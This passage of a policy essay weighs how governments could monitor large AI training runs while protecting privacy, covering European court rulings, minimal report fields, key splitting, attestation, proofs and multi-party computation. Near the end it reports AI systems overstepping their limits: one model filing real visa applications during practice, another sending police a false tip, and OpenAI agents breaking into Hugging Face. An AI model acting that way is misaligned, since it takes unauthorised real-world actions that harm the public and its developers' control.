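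The biologist whose cloud records went to three American agencies would have much more protection under this ruling. The judges treat automated analysis of data from another authority as a change of purpose, so an agency that merged her files would need a new legal basis. It would need a further justification if its software inferred that she was ill. But the case concerned the police, and the judges might accept weaker reasons from a regulator with no power to arrest her.

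### Encryption and *Podchasov v. Russia*

Russia required the messaging service Telegram to store its users' messages and metadata, and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt the messages. In 2017 one of those services, the FSB, ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do so for those users without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

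In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. The court objected to the storage of everyone's communications, the security services' direct access to them without adequate safeguards, and the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. The digital-rights group EFF emphasizes the court's point that weakening encryption can expose all users to indiscriminate surveillance.

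A European government that ordered Nvidia to weaken confidential computing for every customer would face the same objection. The ruling would be a weaker argument against an order to unlock one suspect's machine, if that were technically possible without affecting others. It would also be a weaker argument against a ban on renting out very large encrypted clusters, because the case concerned private messages, not model training.

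### A European duty to keep cloud records

The AI Act makes developers report on their largest models but does not make cloud companies store records about their customers. Suppose the EU required cloud companies to keep records for two years on everyone who rents an AI chip: their name and address, their monthly chip hours, the IP address of each login and a minute-by-minute log of chip use. Officials could request any of these records. No European court has ruled on such a law, so we can only infer from these cases whether it would be upheld.

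Preventing a catastrophic attack would easily qualify as a legitimate aim. "AI safety" alone might be too vague, since it could cover anything from biological weapons to biased hiring software.

**Suitability.** The records would help officials find undeclared training runs. Customers could still split their work among several providers, but the Court of Justice did not treat criminals' ability to avoid the 2006 directive as a reason to reject it.

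The duty would probably fail the necessity test. In 2020 the court also applied its ban on general retention to hosting providers, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so cloud companies' customers could rely on that ban. The duty would cover even a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, which isn't enough to train a dangerous model. A threshold of 70,000 chip hours a year would exclude her. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, 70,000 chip hours amount to about $10^{23}$ operations, or 1% of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Chip hours are also an objective criterion, which the court requires for targeted retention.

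**Categories of data.** The four kinds of records would probably fare differently:

| Record | Could companies keep it on every customer? |
|---|---|
| Name and address | Probably, since the court allowed this for users of communications services |
| Monthly chip hours | Probably, because 12 totals a year reveal little about a private life |
| Login IP addresses | Probably, if companies keep them strictly apart from the other records |
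| Minute-by-minute logs | Probably not, because they can show when an individual works, sleeps and travels |

Keeping all records for two years would repeat the directive's mistake. Large training runs last weeks or months, so a legislature might justify keeping the logs for six months and names for longer, but it would have to explain both periods.

Someone outside the regulator would have to approve linking any name to a detailed log. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could hardly approve its own requests. An independent body would also have to audit whether the records are kept separate.

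In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data labelled with a code instead of a name isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. It remains personal data for whoever holds the key linking codes to names. A regulator might therefore face lighter rules when examining coded logs for signs of a large training run, but only if it could not demand the key.

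A government might instead invoke national security and order companies to keep all their records. A credible warning that a particular group planned an attack with a stolen model might justify such an order temporarily. A general fear of future models probably would not, because if it did, almost any technology could justify a permanent order.

### Drawing lines in Europe and America

An American court would probably leave names and chip hours unprotected under *Miller*, and might protect the login records after *Chatrie*. It would have no established test for whether keeping all four kinds of records together goes too far. People can also challenge surveillance powers earlier in Europe. The judges struck down a power that Hamburg's police had never used, whereas the biologist might have to wait for a prosecution, which may never happen. Foreigners are also better protected in Europe, because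 EU data protection law doesn't depend on nationality.

Kerr complains that courts can't say how many days of records amount to a search. European judges mostly avoid this problem by leaving the numbers to legislators. The Court of Justice found that the directive gave no objective basis for its retention period, but never said that two years was too long. European judges can do this because they are reviewing a law, which a legislature can rewrite, whereas an American judge in a criminal trial has to decide whether an officer went too far with a particular suspect.

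His complaint still partly applies in Europe. The Court of Justice changed its position on IP addresses within four years, which La Quadrature du Net blames on pressure from governments that had deliberately ignored the earlier rulings for a decade.

European remedies can be weak as well. EU law largely lets national courts decide whether to admit evidence from unlawfully kept records, although they must disregard it if the defendant can't comment on it effectively. Dwyer won his challenge to general retention in 2022, but Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his murder conviction two years later.

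## Collecting less and controlling who can look

Legislators who want a monitoring law to stay within the limits European judges have set can start from two rules in EU data protection law. *Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. *Purpose limitation* ties data to the purpose it was collected for.

Suppose a regulator must learn of every training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP and should learn as little else as possible.

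### A minimal report and a maximal one

A compute provider could show that a large run took place by reporting only four facts: a customer number that only the provider can match to a name, a rough range for the compute used, the months in which the job began and ended, and the provider's name. Such a report might read "Customer 58213, 1 to 3 × $10^{26}$ operations, March to June, Provider A." The table compares this with the report officials might request if nobody objected.

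| Field | Minimal report | Maximal report | What the extra detail could tell an official about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A random number | Legal name, owners and key staff | Does she work on AI, and for whom? |
| Compute | A band | Exact total and a minute-by-minute log | When does she work, sleep and take holidays? |
| Dates | First and last month | The time of every login | Was she working on the night of the protest? |
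| Provider | Company name | Data center, and the IP address of each login | Which city was she in, and whose network was she using? |
| Payment | Nothing | Bank account and payer | Which charity, employer or investor supports her? |
| Purpose | Nothing | Project description | Is she studying a disease, a weapon or a political movement? |
| Colleagues | Nothing | Everyone with access to the account | Whom does she work with? |
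| Content | Nothing | Code, data and stored files | What do her files show about her, or about her patients? |

Each extra field has a legitimate use. For example, payment details can expose a front company, and login addresses can show that two accounts belong to one team. Giving total compute as a band matters because an exact total can reveal which developer filed the report. If a developer has published a figure of $2.7 \times 10^{26}$, anyone who sees that figure in a report can match it to the developer.

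The most useful addition would be a yes-or-no statement from the provider on whether the customer had shown proof of notifying the authorities about the run, as the EU's AI Act requires above its own threshold. If the answer was yes, the regulator would already have the developer's account of the run, so officials would need to ask the provider for a name only when the answer was no.

### Why a customer number hides so little

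A customer number protects someone only if many customers could be behind it. Suppose 20 developers in the world run jobs this large, rent evenly from four providers and start in random months. Apart from the true customer, the number of developers that match a report's provider and starting month is on average

$$19 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.4.$$

An official who reads the trade press could usually name the customer, because large developers announce their cloud contracts and release their models soon after training.

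With a lower threshold and 100,000 customers, the same two facts would leave about 2,000 candidates. But if a customer keeps the same number for years, each new report rules out more candidates. A second would leave about 43, and a third would leave one. Issuing a new number for every report would prevent this, but the regulator could no longer see that one customer had run several jobs.

Providers might instead derive the customer number from the customer's tax number, using a *hash function* that scrambles it the same way every time. All providers would then get the same number for a customer without exchanging names. A hash can't be unscrambled directly, but American employers' tax numbers have only nine digits, and a gaming graphics card can try all billion combinations in seconds. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but anyone who holds the key still can.

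The largest developers therefore have the least need for pseudonyms, which also work worst for them, because the public already knows that companies like OpenAI and Google train huge models. A law with a high threshold could name the company and leave out its employees, owners and users. Pseudonyms are more useful under a low threshold, which would cover individuals and small firms like the biologist's.

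### How the controls fail

A high threshold is the strongest control because it keeps most people out of the file. It fails if legislators lower it, or if they leave it unchanged while computing gets cheaper, as they did with the cash-reporting threshold for banks during inflation. Short retention fails when copies in backups, other agencies' files or old search results outlast the original record, so a deletion rule has to cover those copies too.

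The provider could withhold the customer's identity until a judge or an independent body approves its release. This adds little risk at the provider, which already knows its customers. But approval could become routine. Between 1979 and 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down only 11 of about 34,000 applications, though it required changes to others. It normally heard only the government's side. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy. A body that approves the release of cloud customers' names could have such a lawyer in every case.

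Encryption can also divide the power to look. Suppose the regulator, a court and the provider each hold part of a key, and any two parts open the file. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least two were would be

$$3(0.05)^2 - 2(0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The benefit of splitting a key depends on the holders being independent of each other. The Clipper Chip plan of the 1990s split each key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and part of the Treasury. Both were in the executive branch, so one president could have put pressure on both. Splitting a key also doesn't stop someone from copying a file once two holders have opened it.

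Logging every search discourages officials from looking up a neighbor or a rival. It does little when their superiors approve the search or nobody reads the log. Agencies also find it hard to keep logs. GAO found that staff shortages and technical problems with logging had left federal agencies less prepared for cyber incidents, and that incomplete logs limit the government's ability to detect and investigate threats. Including a hash of the previous entry in each new one makes tampering detectable, because altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain.

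Exceptions can weaken a ban on sharing data with police or intelligence agencies, and a court may enforce the ban only after the data has been shared, as happened when the IRS gave data to ICE. The ban would be stronger if the law also made improperly shared records inadmissible in court and let the people named in them sue. It doesn't help if an intelligence agency holds the data itself.

### When the law expires

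A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Congress gave section 215, the basis for the telephone program, an expiry date of 2005 and then kept extending it. The bulk collection was still secret during the early renewals, so the public could not debate it. A sunset clause works better if, before each renewal, the agency must publish how often it used its power and what it found.

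Letting a law expire can also remove privacy protections. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking, but requires them to first remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025 before Congress revived it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that it was nearing expiry again in November 2026, while a White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. If the Act expired, so would the duty to remove personal details. A compute law should therefore keep its privacy rules in force after the power to collect ends, until the agency has deleted the last record.

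### Checking a run without seeing it

Technical methods could replace some of the trust that these controls require. The most mature is hardware attestation, the signed proof used in confidential computing, which can also show what software is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how an outsider could use it to confirm that a particular model produced a given answer. The large cloud companies offer attestation only partly. Google sells virtual machines with it, but its Vertex AI service doesn't provide it when customers run Gemini, and neither does Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock.

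Attestation usually comes with a *secure enclave*, such as the virtual machines in Nvidia's confidential computing. A developer could put its records into one, and a regulator could receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies the idea to safety audits in which both sides have secrets. Each party checks the enclave's signed report of the software it is running, and a new key generated at startup ties that party's encrypted connection to the reported software. The records' secrecy still depends on that software, because a program that nobody has inspected could copy everything out. A program that only compares a total with a threshold would be short enough for both sides to read.

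Enclaves are also open to physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. With physical access to the servers, they extracted the keys that Intel's and AMD's attestation relies on. A developer with its own data center has the same access. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also how nuclear inspections work.

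Speed is a problem on older chips. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), Nvidia's H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers in this mode, which adds substantially to training time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) avoids this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The developer trains normally, and an enclave on an ordinary processor later repeats randomly chosen parts of the work. If the developer had falsified 1% of the parts, checking 300 would catch at least one with a probability of

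$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The developer would have to keep intermediate versions of the model for the check, so this method collects less but stores more.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. It needs no trusted chip but takes a great deal of computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one training step on 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the setting, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. But a laptop verified the proof of a whole run in under a fifth of a second. The method covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model.

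*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the cost for models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). It does so by adding up separate timings of each operation, for one passage of 512 tokens at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one such step takes

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times 512 \approx 4 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations.}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ operations is 2.5 trillion times larger. Ansari rates proof of training among the least mature methods, and these results support that.

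### Accounting for every chip

A valid proof about a declared run doesn't rule out an undeclared one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests closing this gap with *compute accounting*, in which a developer proves that none of its jobs belonged to a forbidden run and that together they account for the full capacity of its data centers, so no large job could be missing. The proofs would need chips that produce reliable records of their work, and on-chip meters are still years away. A regulator would also need to know how many chips the developer has, so it would still need the chip register.

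For smaller clusters, a simple calculation can replace most of this monitoring. Ten thousand H100s, each running at a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, would need 116 days to reach the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. If no job on the cluster ran that long and none was part of a larger job elsewhere, the owner has not crossed the threshold and doesn't need to prove anything about the work.

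### Adding up a customer's use across providers

A customer can stay below the threshold at each of several providers. *Multi-party computation* would let the providers add up their figures without showing them to each other. Suppose a customer has used 5, 4 and 3 units at providers A, B and C, where a unit is $10^{25}$ operations. Each provider splits its figure into three random shares whose sum has the right last two digits, keeps one and sends the others out:

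| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 5 | 61 | 27 | 17 |
| B splits 4 | 12 | 80 | 12 |
| C splits 3 | 45 | 9 | 49 |
| Last two digits of the column total | 18 | 16 | 78 |

Each provider announces only its column total. The column totals add up to 112, and the last two digits give the true total of 12 units, or $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is above the threshold. No provider has seen another's figure. A longer version of the method would reveal only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

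The technique works at modest scale. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beets without revealing their bids. It might also ease the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim noticed when providers compare customer lists. But providers would still need a common identifier to match records for the same customer, and that feature made older databases so easy to search. A customer who rents through three shell companies would also look like three customers unless each provider checked who owns the companies.

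### What deletion costs an investigator

Each privacy rule hides something that an investigator may need, though some of the losses are avoidable:

| Rule | What it could hide | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No reports below the threshold | A run split into smaller jobs | Providers keep a running total for each customer |
| A new customer number for every report | Repeated jobs by one customer | The provider links them if a judge agrees |
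| No login addresses | Several accounts run by one team | The provider keeps them briefly, apart from names |
| Early deletion of logs | The cause of an incident that someone discovers late | An order to preserve particular logs |

The running total is especially useful for how little it reveals. Suppose a customer spreads $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations evenly over a year. A provider that deletes all usage records after six months never has records of more than half of that, which is below the threshold. If it deletes the logs but keeps one total per customer, it can detect the run without knowing when anyone worked. Heim and colleagues similarly favor selective, high-level records, but they also want records that help establish afterwards who caused an incident, and a total is little use for that.

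Incidents can go unnoticed for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. One model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form but filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, in May and August. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it probably couldn't have reconstructed either case. A 90-day limit might have preserved the evidence about the tip but not about what the first model filed in May.

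An order to preserve logs doesn't help if the logs are gone before anyone suspects a problem. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance for incidents and near-misses during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what an agent did.

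### Is collecting less enough?

Egan and Heim are the most optimistic about limiting data collection. They write that monitoring compute through providers "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective". That is true of keeping a running total of a customer's compute use, but not of the identity records their own scheme would require. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious. They would exclude small-scale computing, use privacy-preserving technology, review the controls periodically and reserve them for risks that governments have to prevent in advance. They also propose multiparty control, so that no party could start a risky training run alone.

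Others think personal data is safe only if nobody collects it. Bruce Schneier, the security expert, called stored personal data "a toxic asset" in 2016, because organizations can't reliably keep thieves out. In 2015, the US government had disclosed that hackers took background-check files on 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. La Quadrature du Net and EDRi, which criticized the Hadopi ruling, also doubt legal safeguards. The risk of theft and misuse is a strong argument against identity checks on every cloud customer, most of whom could never train a dangerous model. It is a much weaker argument against reports on a few enormous training runs, because without any data officials would have to take developers at their word.

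Some safety researchers want developers to disclose considerably more. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants developers to report near-misses, preserve specified data and accept independent investigations of serious cases. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as "security-critical", like nuclear power and aviation, and make incident reporting a legal duty. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to build their next models.

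These demands conflict with privacy mainly when an incident involves the public, because the evidence is then what people typed. A log of what an AI agent did in a test may be thousands of pages long but name almost nobody, so developers can keep it for years. A reasonable rule would be to delete ordinary conversations early, preserve those linked to a suspected incident, and let outside investigators read them at the company without taking copies.

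Limiting how reports can be used can also make them more informative. Hoefer notes that a candid report showing what engineers knew and when is as valuable to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. A company's lawyers will therefore want it to contain as little as possible. GovAI suggests piloting *safe harbor* arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and honestly.

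### Who should hold the data

Egan and Heim would give the job to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency that knows the cloud industry, answers to Congress and has to follow published rules. But it also enforces export controls and can refer cases for prosecution, so the same department would receive the safety reports and punish the customers. It would need separate staff and files for each task.

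An AI safety or security institute has more technical skill and no police powers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department, is the American one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as badly weakened. It gets \$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money and influence. An institute in this condition could not credibly promise to refuse an improper request from the president's staff.

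The US government is instead building a reporting system under the Super Intelligence Force, which is led by an intelligence official. President Trump announced the force on October 4, 2026. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include Clayton, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

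Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is designing the system AI companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules). The task force calls disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement set out no penalties for companies that refuse. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, so developers may start sending it reports before Congress has decided what the reports may contain or who may read them.

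An intelligence-led body can compare an incident with what spies know about foreign hackers, store secrets securely and act quickly. But purpose limitation is hardest for such a body, because intelligence work consists of combining records from different sources. Secrecy would also make abuse harder to discover. The CIA won *CIA v. Sims* because of a legal power to protect intelligence sources. That power now belongs to the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force.

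Industry might also hold the records. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. If this organization held the raw records, the government would not, but the companies would be judging one another and could learn their rivals' secrets. Customers might lose Fourth Amendment protection unless a court treated the organization as a government agent.

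Aviation has a better model. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run a confidential reporting program because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The arrangement works because NASA understands aircraft and has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents.

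For AI, a properly funded and independent CAISSI could receive the detailed incident reports, as NASA does for aviation. A civilian regulator would hold the four-field reports on large runs, and compute providers would keep the customers' names. Intelligence agencies could ask about a particular customer if an independent body agreed, and could warn the regulator about threats without searching its files. This would be slower than using a single database. In an emergency, the independent body might have to rule within hours, or review an urgent request afterwards and order the data deleted if the request was unjustified.

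Such an arrangement needs a statute, because a president could undo an executive order in a day. Michael could adopt parts of it sooner, such as a deletion date, a log of searches and a form with no space for users' names. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027.
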